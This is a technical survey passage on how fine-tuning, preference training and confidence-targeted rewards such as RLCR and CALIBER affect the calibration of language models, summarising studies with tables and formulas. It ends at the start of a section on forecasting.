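In *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, He, Chen and Zhu (2023) measured how fine-tuning affects the calibration of RoBERTa, a model that learns by guessing hidden words in a text. Before fine-tuning, its guesses had an ECE between 0.03 and 0.08 on seven collections of text. The researchers then trained it to judge whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. Its ECE was 0.024 on other Quora questions but 0.101 on pairs of tweets, although its accuracy was only five points lower on the tweets (86% rather than 91%).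 As training went on, its average confidence rose on every kind of text. Confidence was highest on Wikipedia passages unrelated to the task, reaching nearly 100% after three passes through the training data.

He et al. attribute this to forgetting. After fine-tuning, the model's internal representations of Quora questions, tweets and Wikipedia passages were much harder to tell apart, so it had less information for recognizing unfamiliar inputs. Methods that kept the model close to its pretrained state generally helped. The best result on tweets came from continuing to train the model to predict hidden words in Wikipedia text during fine-tuning, with the original model's predictions as targets. This cut the ECE on tweets to 0.013 without lowering accuracy on them.

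LoRA improved calibration less reliably. It lowered the ECE on tweets, but only to 0.086. On a commonsense task, it lowered the out-of-domain ECE from 0.088 to 0.044 but raised the in-domain ECE from 0.014 to 0.051.

### Examples the model already knows

Newer models can already answer many of the questions in a typical fine-tuning set. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, found that these examples contribute most to overconfidence. They asked Llama 3 8B science questions from OpenBookQA, several times each, and sorted the questions into known and unknown by whether the model could already answer them. They then built six equal-sized training sets, ranging from all unknown to all known, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each.

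Calibration got worse as the share of known questions in the training data rose, both on OpenBookQA and on two other question sets. One known question in five was enough to harm calibration somewhat. Accuracy followed no clear pattern. When all the training questions were known, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept climbing, whereas accuracy and confidence rose together when all were unknown. By step 600, the model trained on unknown questions also separated its right answers from its wrong ones better, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.77. The model trained on known questions had an average confidence above 85% even when it was wrong.

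A model can learn little from a known question except to be more confident, so training on it starts to harm calibration almost at once. Selection probably adds to the effect. If a training set contains only questions that the model answers correctly, its first choice is always right, and even a justified confidence of 70% is too low for that set. Training only on unknown questions has the reverse effect, because the model's first choice is always wrong. Both sets are therefore artificial. Deleting known questions was not a reliable remedy, since deleting a quarter of them improved calibration on the science questions of ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA.

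The method that Wang and colleagues propose, CogCalib, keeps every example but discourages further confidence on those the model has mastered:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + I\,\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}, \qquad I = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } -\log p \le t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}$ is a penalty on confidence and $\alpha$ sets its strength. An example counts as known if its loss is at or below the threshold $t$. Which examples count as known changes during training, so the method regularly tests the model on a sample of the training questions and picks the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues tried three penalties. Label smoothing lowers the correct label's target slightly below 100% and spreads the remainder over the other labels.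 A second version applies only when the leading label is too far ahead. The third penalises low-entropy distributions, which are concentrated on very few labels.

The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B, with the range across the three penalties in the last column.

| Training set | Examples | Error rate after SFT | ECE after SFT | ECE with CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 580 | 22.0% | 0.205 | 0.070–0.094 |
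| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 18.6% | 0.165 | 0.042–0.074 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 2,258 | 15.5% | 0.148 | 0.010–0.041 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,452 | 15.2% | 0.112 | 0.025–0.073 |
| BoolQ | 8,427 | 9.9% | 0.095 | 0.020–0.077 |

After ordinary SFT, the ECE is almost as large as the error rate. This happens when a model is nearly certain of almost all its answers, because the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is then roughly its error rate. The larger training sets seem to have lowered the ECE mainly by reducing mistakes. On WinoGrande, training on four times as many examples lowered the error rate by 6.5 percentage points and the ECE by 5.7.

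CogCalib had little effect on accuracy. It also improved calibration under shift, though by less than it did in-domain. Wang and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on OpenBookQA on psychology questions, where ordinary SFT had an ECE of 0.234 and the three versions of CogCalib had 0.095 to 0.148. Label smoothing had the lowest ECE of the three in-domain (0.025) but the highest on psychology (0.148), while the entropy penalty went from the highest (0.073) to the lowest (0.095). A developer who chose between the versions by in-domain ECE would therefore have picked the one with the worst calibration on psychology.

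### Effects beyond the fine-tuning task

The finding that new knowledge is good for calibration has limits. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B new facts about 200 invented authors. The model's accuracy on questions about these facts rose from 53.5% to 83.5%, but its scores on four general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points on average, and its score on TruthfulQA fell by 13.9 points.

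They also derived a bound on the damage from each training step. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and $L$ is the current training loss, the loss on old tasks rises by at most

$$C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2 L,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. Unfamiliar facts have a high loss, so they permit more forgetting. Prashant and colleagues therefore made the learning rate inversely proportional to $\sqrt{L}$. The model learned the new facts about as well (83.3%), with almost no average loss on the general benchmarks and a drop of 2.6 points on TruthfulQA, and its calibration deteriorated less than under ordinary SFT. The unknown questions in Wang and colleagues' experiment were still about science, a subject the model had met before, which may explain why they did less harm.

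Fine-tuning can also make a model overconfident on kinds of input that were not in the training data. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, trained three models to follow instructions and tested them on the same exam questions in 42 languages. In Yoruba, which was not in the training data, accuracy stayed the same while confidence increased. Calibration worsened most in Gemma 2 2B. After training on one instruction dataset, its accuracy across all the languages rose from 33% to 37%, but its ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.317. Label smoothing during training kept the ECE at 0.044 with almost the same accuracy. On a second, harder benchmark, Mistral 7B's calibration improved slightly even without smoothing.

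Fine-tuning can also make a model less confident. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), LoRA training on Arabic increased the entropy of Qwen3-4B's answers in every language tested, with almost no change in the probability of the correct answer. The model was well calibrated before training, which mostly spread its probabilities more evenly.

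### Whether confidence still ranks the outputs

Many applications only need to rank outputs by confidence, for example to send the least certain tenth of translations to a human. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examines how fine-tuning affects this ranking in 216 combinations of twelve confidence scores, six models and three tasks (translation from English to Afrikaans, reading comprehension and school mathematics).

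The study uses the prediction–rejection ratio (PRR), which is based on discarding outputs one by one, starting with the least confident, and tracking the average quality of the rest. A score of 1 means that confidence ranks the outputs as well as their true quality would, 0 means that it does no better than random, and a negative score means that it does worse. Like AUC, PRR depends only on the ranking, so it measures discrimination rather than calibration in the strict sense, although the study uses the word "calibration".

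After SFT, PRR was worse in 112 combinations and better in 104. The change was statistically significant in 43 of the 112 and 47 of the 104. The study concludes that nobody can predict from the original model whether PRR will get better or worse.

The even split may partly reflect how the study counts its twelve scores. Two of them are average token probability and average token entropy, and high entropy means low confidence. If the study had reversed the entropy score so that both measured confidence, the two should mostly have improved or worsened together. Instead they changed by nearly equal amounts in opposite directions. For BART, a small older model, the changes were +0.626 and −0.638 on reading comprehension, and −0.467 and +0.467 on mathematics. In a separate test on TruthfulQA, the two scores had AUCs of 0.687 and 0.317 for the original Qwen 2.5 14B. These add up to about 1, as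 they would if one ranking were the reverse of the other.

Several of the other scores follow entropy's pattern, so the count probably includes many changes twice, once as a gain and once as a loss. Average token probability, taken alone, ranked outputs better after fine-tuning in 13 of the 18 model-task pairs. Four of the five declines were in mathematics.

Much of the change also came early. Some of the models were not really attempting the task before fine-tuning, so the study repeats the comparison between the first pass through the data and the last. PRR fell in 110 combinations, but only two of the declines were significant.

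The study also varied the amount of training data, using 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples. With a fixed number of passes over the data, more examples also meant more training steps, and the amount made a significant difference to PRR in 31 of the 216 combinations. With the number of steps fixed at 2,500, it made a significant difference in only 13, so the length of training seems to account for much of the effect. However, each setting had only three runs, which is too few to detect small differences.

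The order changes because fine-tuning raised token probabilities on most outputs, whether or not the outputs improved. For Llama 3.1 8B on reading comprehension, 51% of answers gained confidence but lost quality between the first pass and the end of training, while 12% lost confidence but gained quality. The study also reports that a score based on how much repeated outputs vary drifted towards underconfidence. Low variation normally indicates high confidence, so the direction of that drift is uncertain too.

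### Why preference training causes overconfidence

After SFT, chatbot developers usually train the model on people's preferences. OpenAI reported in 2023 that this had damaged GPT-4's calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in four open models. One was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback and the other three with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

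Xiao and colleagues trace the problem to preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a model that reflected their views would favour A 70% of the time. After preference training, it favours A far more often. Reinforcement learning encourages this because a model that gives answer A with probability $p$ has an expected reward of

$$p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B,$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards for the two answers. This is a straight line in $p$, so if A has the higher reward, the best choice is always A. The improper linear score pays for exaggeration in the same way. Developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits the collapse but does not make 70% the target. DPO has a similar weakness, since each training pair records a winner and a loser and says nothing about how many people disagreed.

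This tendency carries over to exam questions, where the models put most of their probability on one option whether or not it is correct. Xiao and colleagues address this with ordinary SFT on the correct answer letters of 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The table compares their method with temperature scaling. It lists the ECE on similar questions first, then the ECE on ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data.

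| Model | After preference training | With temperature scaling | After SFT on questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

SFT clearly improved in-domain calibration more than temperature scaling did. On ARC-Challenge, SFT was far better for two models, about the same for Llama, and worse for Vicuna. Accuracy also rose slightly.

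The fine-tuning procedure that made Wang and colleagues' models overconfident made Xiao and colleagues' models less overconfident. One likely reason is that the latter were already too confident before fine-tuning and got between 37% and 57% of the in-domain questions wrong. Confident mistakes have a very high loss, so training on such questions first reduces misplaced confidence. Xiao and colleagues' low learning rate may also have contributed.

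Training for higher accuracy brought back some of the miscalibration. When Xiao and colleagues also trained Llama to predict the text of the questions, its in-domain accuracy rose from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090, even with an added penalty on calibration error. They argue that no model can be perfectly calibrated above some level of accuracy. This can't be true of the confidence a model attaches to its chosen answers, because a model that is right 83% of the time could keep the same answers and be perfectly calibrated by stating 83% confidence in each. The trade-off more likely comes from the training method.

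### When fine-tuning improves calibration

The lowest calibration error in any of these studies comes from ordinary SFT. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, used data from RTL.lu, a Luxembourgish news site whose readers can like or dislike each other's comments. A model had to predict a reader's next reaction from between 3 and 72 past ones. Schwager and colleagues fine-tuned two Ministral 3 models on 57,185 cases from 3,247 readers and tested them on 13,759 cases from 783 others. The baseline is the share of likes among the reader's past reactions.

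| Forecaster | Accuracy | AUC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's past share of likes | 59.0% | 0.55 | 0.248 | 0.064 |
| Ministral 3 8B, original | 53.6% | 0.59 | 0.294 | 0.200 |
| Ministral 3 8B, fine-tuned | 75.8% | 0.83 | 0.162 | 0.0056 |
| Ministral 3 3B, fine-tuned | 70.9% | 0.76 | 0.188 | 0.0087 |

The original 8B model was worse than the baseline on every metric except AUC, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. After fine-tuning, its ECE was about as low as the test could measure, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get roughly 0.006 by chance with this many cases. Its AUC also rose sharply, so the low ECE did not come from simply predicting close to the base rate.

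This dataset, with 57,185 cases, was not small. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) got a smaller improvement with far fewer examples. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on 500 examples from each of four classification tasks and Qwen3-4B on 250 from each, using LoRA with an added penalty for drifting from the original model's word probabilities. In-domain ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.061 for the smaller model and from 0.084 to 0.033 for the larger. Across nine shifted test sets, average ECE fell from 0.289 to 0.126 for the smaller model and from 0.182 to 0.126 for the larger.

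These studies differ from the unfavourable ones in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most, but the number of passes through the training data is a strong candidate. Schwager and colleagues and Saeed and colleagues both made only one pass. During the first pass, the loss on each example is computed before the model has trained on it, so misplaced confidence raises the loss as much as it would on new data. In later passes, the model may already have memorised the answer.

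Another likely reason is noise in the outcomes. A model can learn to be certain of the answer to an exam question because only one answer is correct, but a reader may like one comment and dislike a very similar one. If 60 of 100 similar comments are liked and the model can't tell them apart, it gets the lowest loss by predicting a 60% chance of a like. Forecasting real events involves the same kind of noise. Noise does little to prevent overconfidence when the dataset is small and training makes many passes, because the model can memorise each case by its incidental details and become certain of its outcome.

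The original models also had more room for improvement. Ministral 3 8B started with an ECE of 0.200, compared with 0.051 for Gemma 2 2B, whose calibration became much worse after instruction-tuning.

Schwager and colleagues tested the model on new readers, but the website and period were the same as in training. Saeed and colleagues tested their models on unfamiliar subjects. Even after temperature scaling, the models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08 to 0.17 on those subjects, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 on the original tasks.

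## Training a model to judge its own answers, and how far the skill transfers

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model a task and changes its confidence as a side effect. Developers can also train the confidence directly, by giving the model examples of how often its answers are right. The examples need questions with known answers, so most come from exams, trivia and mathematics. The training is useful beyond those questions only if the model learns something general about its mistakes, not just which kinds of training question it tends to get wrong.

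### The first experiments

*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers. The training set had about 10,000 arithmetic problems, mostly addition and subtraction, grouped by features such as the operation and the number of digits. Each example contained a problem, GPT-3's answer, and a confidence equal to GPT-3's accuracy on that problem's group. The labels were crude, because an easy problem in a hard group got a low confidence even if GPT-3 had answered it correctly.

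They then tested the model on two kinds of arithmetic that it had not trained on. Multiplication and division problems were somewhat harder than the training problems. Questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime number below 100, were much easier, with GPT-3's median accuracy across groups at 65%, compared with 21% on the training problems. The table gives the Brier scores of four sources of confidence in the same answers.

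| Source of confidence | Several correct answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verbalised confidence | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Trained probability of the token "True" | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| GPT-3's original token probabilities | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Average accuracy in training, stated every time | 0.341 | 0.153 |

The trained verbalised confidence was too low on the questions with several correct answers, because the model had learned it from problems that it mostly got wrong. It still did much better there than the alternatives. But the constant in the last row is a weak baseline, since it reflects GPT-3's accuracy on the old problems. A forecaster who always stated GPT-3's accuracy on the new problems would score about 0.244 on the questions with several answers and 0.146 on multiplication and division (the constant's score minus the square of its gap from the new accuracy).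 The trained confidence was slightly better than this on the questions with several answers but worse on multiplication and division, where GPT-3's original token probabilities were best.

Putting 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning on thousands. GPT-3 therefore probably already had much of the relevant information and only needed to learn how to report it.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models at Anthropic to predict, before attempting a question, whether they would answer it correctly. The researchers added a small output layer that produces a single probability, and trained it on whether the model's sampled answers were right. Models trained only on trivia produced probabilities that clearly helped to separate the mathematics, coding and story-completion questions they could answer from those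 they could not, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated on those tasks.

A model trained to judge its own answers might learn only how hard questions are in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other model's, so the models had learned something about their own abilities as well as general difficulty.

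### From repeated answers to a stated probability

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, gave each question its own target instead of one target for a whole group. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model each training question ten times. Record the most common answer and its share of the ten, which is the output consistency.
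2. Measure how often the most common answer is right at each level of consistency. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions that mostly have ten options, an answer given eight times out of ten might be right only 35% of the time.
3. Use this observed accuracy as the target confidence, after adding a random number between −0.05 and 0.05.
4. Fine-tune the model to reply with its most common answer and the target confidence.

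Repeated sampling is needed only during training, and the trained model answers each new question once. The method also avoids the overconfidence that ordinary fine-tuning on a small dataset can cause. Steyvers and colleagues used at most 2,000 questions from each source and trained on them for five or ten passes. A model that memorises these examples memorises confidences such as 35%, not the correct answers. Overall accuracy hardly changed after training.

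The second step is essential. When Steyvers and colleagues skipped it and trained GPT-4.1 mini to report its raw consistency, AUC stayed about the same, but ECE was 0.31 instead of 0.05 on MMLU-Pro and 0.37 instead of 0.04 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The random noise made no clear difference to either measure, but it did make the model use more of the scale, with 81 distinct confidence values on trivia questions instead of 12.

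After training on GSM8K, GPT-4.1 mini's ECE on other GSM8K questions fell from 0.75 to 0.04. The starting figure is high partly because of how Steyvers and colleagues chose the questions. To get an even spread of answer consistency, they dropped many questions that the model always answered the same way, and it had answered most of those correctly. The model got only 21% of the remaining test questions right while stating confidences of around 85% to 95%. The final ECE of 0.04 is better evidence that the training worked, although it comes from test questions selected in the same way.

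The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and trivia together and tested them on medical questions from MetaMedQA, legal questions from LegalBench, and TruthfulQA. The last column of each group in the table shows the result of adding a second training exercise, in which the model picks which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly.

| Model and test set | ECE: before / after / with comparisons | AUC: before / after / with comparisons |
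|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, TruthfulQA | 0.10 / 0.18 / 0.13 | 0.67 / 0.73 / 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, MetaMedQA | 0.23 / 0.18 / 0.15 | 0.71 / 0.75 / 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, LegalBench | 0.33 / 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.58 / 0.63 / 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, TruthfulQA | 0.08 / 0.18 / 0.18 | 0.66 / 0.67 / 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MetaMedQA | 0.27 / 0.09 / 0.05 | 0.54 / 0.71 / 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, LegalBench | 0.34 / 0.08 / 0.03 | 0.60 / 0.64 / 0.71 |

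Calibration improved on the medical and legal questions but got worse on TruthfulQA for both models. The low initial error there was probably a coincidence. GPT-4.1 mini already answered 81% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly, and a model that gives about 90% confidence on every question has an ECE of about 0.10 on such a set. Training on much harder questions probably made its confidence too low, as in Lin and colleagues' experiment. The format may also have contributed, since TruthfulQA offers two options and a guess is right half of the time. GPT-4.1 mini's AUC on TruthfulQA still rose, so its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than before training.

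Training on a single source gave erratic results. After training only on MMLU-Pro, GPT-4.1 mini had an ECE of 0.04 on trivia, lower than the 0.08 it had after training on trivia itself. After training only on trivia, its ECE on GSM8K was 0.38, and its accuracy there fell from 21% to 6%.

Training a model to compare two questions did not improve the confidence it stated for a single question, and training it to state confidence did not improve its comparisons. This is surprising if both tasks use the same internal estimate of the chance of being right. Training on both tasks improved stated confidence in the new domains on average, as the table shows, but Llama was worse at comparisons than after training on comparisons alone. The joint training probably also used more examples, so the variety of tasks may not explain the whole gain.

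### Accuracy near the training data, consistency further away

Steyvers and colleagues derived their targets from output consistency, so we would expect their models to report consistency on new questions too. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) found in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* that models do this even when trained directly on their own accuracy.

They trained ten small open models on multiple-choice questions from science, medicine and arithmetic. The models had to answer without any intermediate reasoning, and to predict their accuracy on a question before answering it. Yax and colleagues defined accuracy as the probability that a model gives to the correct option. They computed output consistency from the same probabilities, with no need for repeated sampling:

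$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities and $M$ is the number of options. $C$ is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 if it spreads it evenly.

The training combined LoRA with a linear probe on the model's final activations. The training data left out whole topics for testing. The medical training data, for example, contained no ophthalmology, physiology or skin disease. Before training, the correlation between the models' verbalised confidence and their accuracy on the test topics averaged 0.04. After training, the correlation between the probe's output and accuracy was 0.73. Part of the gain may come from replacing a verbal statement with a probe.

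Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with both accuracy and consistency. On medical questions from the unfamiliar topics, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The arithmetic test questions were close to familiar ones, since they were easy multiplications and the training data included harder multiplications and easy additions.

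Distance from the training data seems to explain the difference. For the models trained on arithmetic, confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but tracked consistency on science and medicine questions. Yax and colleagues also measured how far each test question was in meaning from the 100 most similar training questions. As this distance grew, confidence tended to move away from accuracy and toward consistency.

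Consistency is a poor guide when a model reliably gives the same wrong answer. Suppose a model puts 97% of its probability on one of four options and 1% on each of the others:

| | Accuracy on the question | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The favoured option is correct | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| The favoured option is wrong | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Confidence based only on consistency must be the same in both rows, so the user can't rely on it to detect the error. Qwen3.5-9B made this mistake on the medical questions, greatly overestimating its accuracy on many where it was close to zero. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options.

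Consistent errors also make calibration depend on the subject. If nine in ten of a model's consistent answers are right in the subjects it trained on, it can learn to give them 90% confidence. If only six in ten are right in a new subject, that confidence is 30 points too high, even though the answers look just as consistent as before. The relation between consistency and accuracy varies a lot in practice. Steyvers and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini's raw consistency had an ECE of 0.29 on the full MMLU-Pro set but only 0.08 on trivia.

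The models learned to track consistency early in training. On science and medicine, longer training made their confidence follow accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the test topics. Yax and colleagues describe this as a model learning its own track record, as an outside observer could. Consistency, by contrast, is a property of the model's current state and is available for any question.

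A probe at the end of a network might pick up consistency simply because the final layers are about to produce the answer, so Yax and colleagues repeated the experiment with a probe halfway through. Its average correlation with accuracy dropped to 0.55, but it still tracked consistency. On arithmetic, the advantage of accuracy over consistency almost disappeared.

These results may not carry over fully to stronger models, because consistency becomes a better sign that an answer is right as a model becomes more accurate. Yax and colleagues also tested only direct recall, so the models had no chance to notice an error while working through a problem.

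### Rewards that include the stated confidence

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This reward can't teach calibration because it doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns an average reward of 0.1, while saying it doesn't know earns 0. The model should therefore always guess, and it gets the same reward whether it claims to be 10% or 99% sure.

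Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which subtracts a Brier penalty. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $q$ be the stated confidence. The reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2.$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \big[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

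For any answer, the model therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating $q=p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which is higher for answers more likely to be right, so the model also has an incentive to choose its best answer. For the guess with a 10% chance of being right, stating 10% gives an average reward of 0.01, while stating 99% gives −0.78.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. This problem would return if the log score replaced the Brier penalty, even with the reward for correctness. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would get $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The Brier penalty avoids this because it can never exceed 1, the reward for a correct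 answer. Similar rewards can score forecasts of world events.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from many questions to create different degrees of uncertainty. They tested the model on six other question sets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. They compared it with alternatives, including a second model trained as a classifier to predict whether the first model's answers were correct.

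| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six other sets | AUC, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model's ECE equalled its error rate on both HotpotQA and the other sets, and its AUC was no better than chance, so it must have been claiming near certainty almost every time. RLCR largely removed this overconfidence on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On the other sets it halved the ECE to 0.21, which Damani and colleagues acknowledge is still large. The model also gave contradictory answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

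The classifier's out-of-domain ECE was nearly as low as RLCR's, so RLCR's larger advantage on unfamiliar tasks was in separating right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues also had the models discuss their uncertainty before stating a confidence. For the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, this lowered the out-of-domain ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.26 even without the discussion, so changing the reward lowered ECE more than changing the prompt did.

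A second experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems. RLCR had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics. On other subjects its ECE was 0.25, compared with 0.49 for the right-or-wrong reward. Supervised fine-tuning on only 500 examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR lowered the out-of-domain ECE to 0.18. But it also lowered out-of-domain accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8%, possibly because the fine-tuning erased some of what the model had learned.

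### Confidence before and after reasoning

RLCR has the model give a single confidence at the end, while the later *RL-ARC* (2026) uses confidence in the reasoning as well as in the answer. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) ask the model for a probability of success twice, once when it has only read the question and again after it has reasoned and answered.

During training, the model answers each question several times. The target for the early probability is the share of those attempts that are correct, because the model produces this probability before each attempt and can't base it on the answer that follows. The target for the late probability is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If six of eight attempts succeed, for example, the early target is 0.75 for all eight, while the late target is 1 for the six successes and 0 for the two failures.

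Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and trained versions with the RLCR reward under the same conditions. On new mathematics problems, CALIBER's late probability had an ECE of 0.028 for the smaller model, compared with 0.092 for RLCR. The ECEs for the larger model were almost equal, at 0.022 for CALIBER and 0.029 for RLCR.

The researchers then tested the models on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and obscure facts (SimpleQA). The table lists the models' ECE and CALIBER's Brier score. The last column, calculated from CALIBER's accuracy, gives the Brier score it would get if it stated that accuracy as its confidence on every question.

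| Model and test set | ECE, right-or-wrong reward | ECE, RLCR | ECE, CALIBER | Brier score, CALIBER | Brier score, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GPQA | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.163 | 0.048 |
| 30B, GPQA | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 | 0.205 | 0.244 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 | 0.170 | 0.245 |
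| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 | 0.214 | 0.047 |

CALIBER had a lower ECE than RLCR in every row, and both were far better than the right-or-wrong reward. On trivia, CALIBER's probabilities were clearly more informative than a constant prediction equal to the average accuracy, but on GPQA this was true only of the larger model. On SimpleQA, both models answered about 5% of the questions correctly and were badly overconfident. So few correct answers make some of the other measures on SimpleQA unreliable.

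To test whether the choice of targets matters, Finlay and colleagues swapped them, so that the early probability had to match the single answer and the late one the success rate. On new mathematics problems, the swapped version of the smaller model was slightly better calibrated (0.024 against 0.028). On all three unfamiliar sets, the swapped versions of both models were less well calibrated. The larger model's ECE on GPQA was 0.143 with the swapped targets and 0.025 with the original ones, and on trivia it was 0.256 and 0.111. The two versions also had different warm-up training, which may account for part of the gap.

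Finlay and colleagues suggest that the early probability makes the model assess the type and difficulty of a question separately from the quality of its own solution. The model's later reasoning changed the estimate only modestly. On the unfamiliar sets, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5 percentage points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong.

### Optimistic and sceptical readings

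Steyvers and colleagues think their results support using this kind of training in high-stakes fields. Yax and colleagues doubt that it teaches models to detect, in general, the errors they make confidently. The two sets of results are compatible. If a model learns to report how consistent its answers are, its confidence will separate right answers from wrong ones better in most new subjects, because consistent answers are usually more accurate, but it will still miss the errors it makes consistently.

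Steyvers and colleagues' in-domain results fit this explanation. On the same test questions, GPT-4.1 mini's trained confidence had an AUC of 0.68 on MMLU-Pro, 0.76 on GSM8K and 0.83 on trivia, while consistency across ten answers had AUCs of 0.71, 0.80 and 0.79. The trained confidence is therefore roughly as good as repeated sampling and takes a tenth of the computation, but it may add little for someone who can generate all ten answers.

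Reinforcement learning could in principle do better. CALIBER sets a target of zero for a question that the model always answers wrongly, however consistent the answers are. RLCR also penalises a confident error every time it occurs. Both methods teach the model about its consistent errors on the training questions, but nobody has shown that it learns to recognise such errors in an unfamiliar subject. The main comparisons in both studies don't include output consistency, so they can't show whether the trained confidence adds any information beyond it.

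Discrimination transferred more reliably than calibration. AUC rose in nearly all of the out-of-domain tests, across different models and training methods. Calibration often failed when the new questions were much easier or harder than the training questions. GPT-3 was underconfident on easier arithmetic, and CALIBER's models were overconfident on obscure facts. The models' confidence on new questions seems to partly reflect their success rate in training, which is much like the effect of a base-rate shift. Training on questions of more varied difficulty might reduce the problem.

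For now, someone using such a model in a new field can reasonably check its least confident answers first, but they would need to test it on questions from that field before treating a stated 80% as an 80% chance of being right.

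## Training a model on real events with scoring rules

Unlike an exam question, a forecasting question has no known answer when it is asked. Once the election is over or the deadline has passed, anyone can score the forecasts made beforehand. Developers can therefore train a model on thousands of past events, provided the model can't see the outcomes. The method resembles RLCR, which scores a model's confidence in its own answer, except that here the model's answer is itself a probability.

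### How the training works

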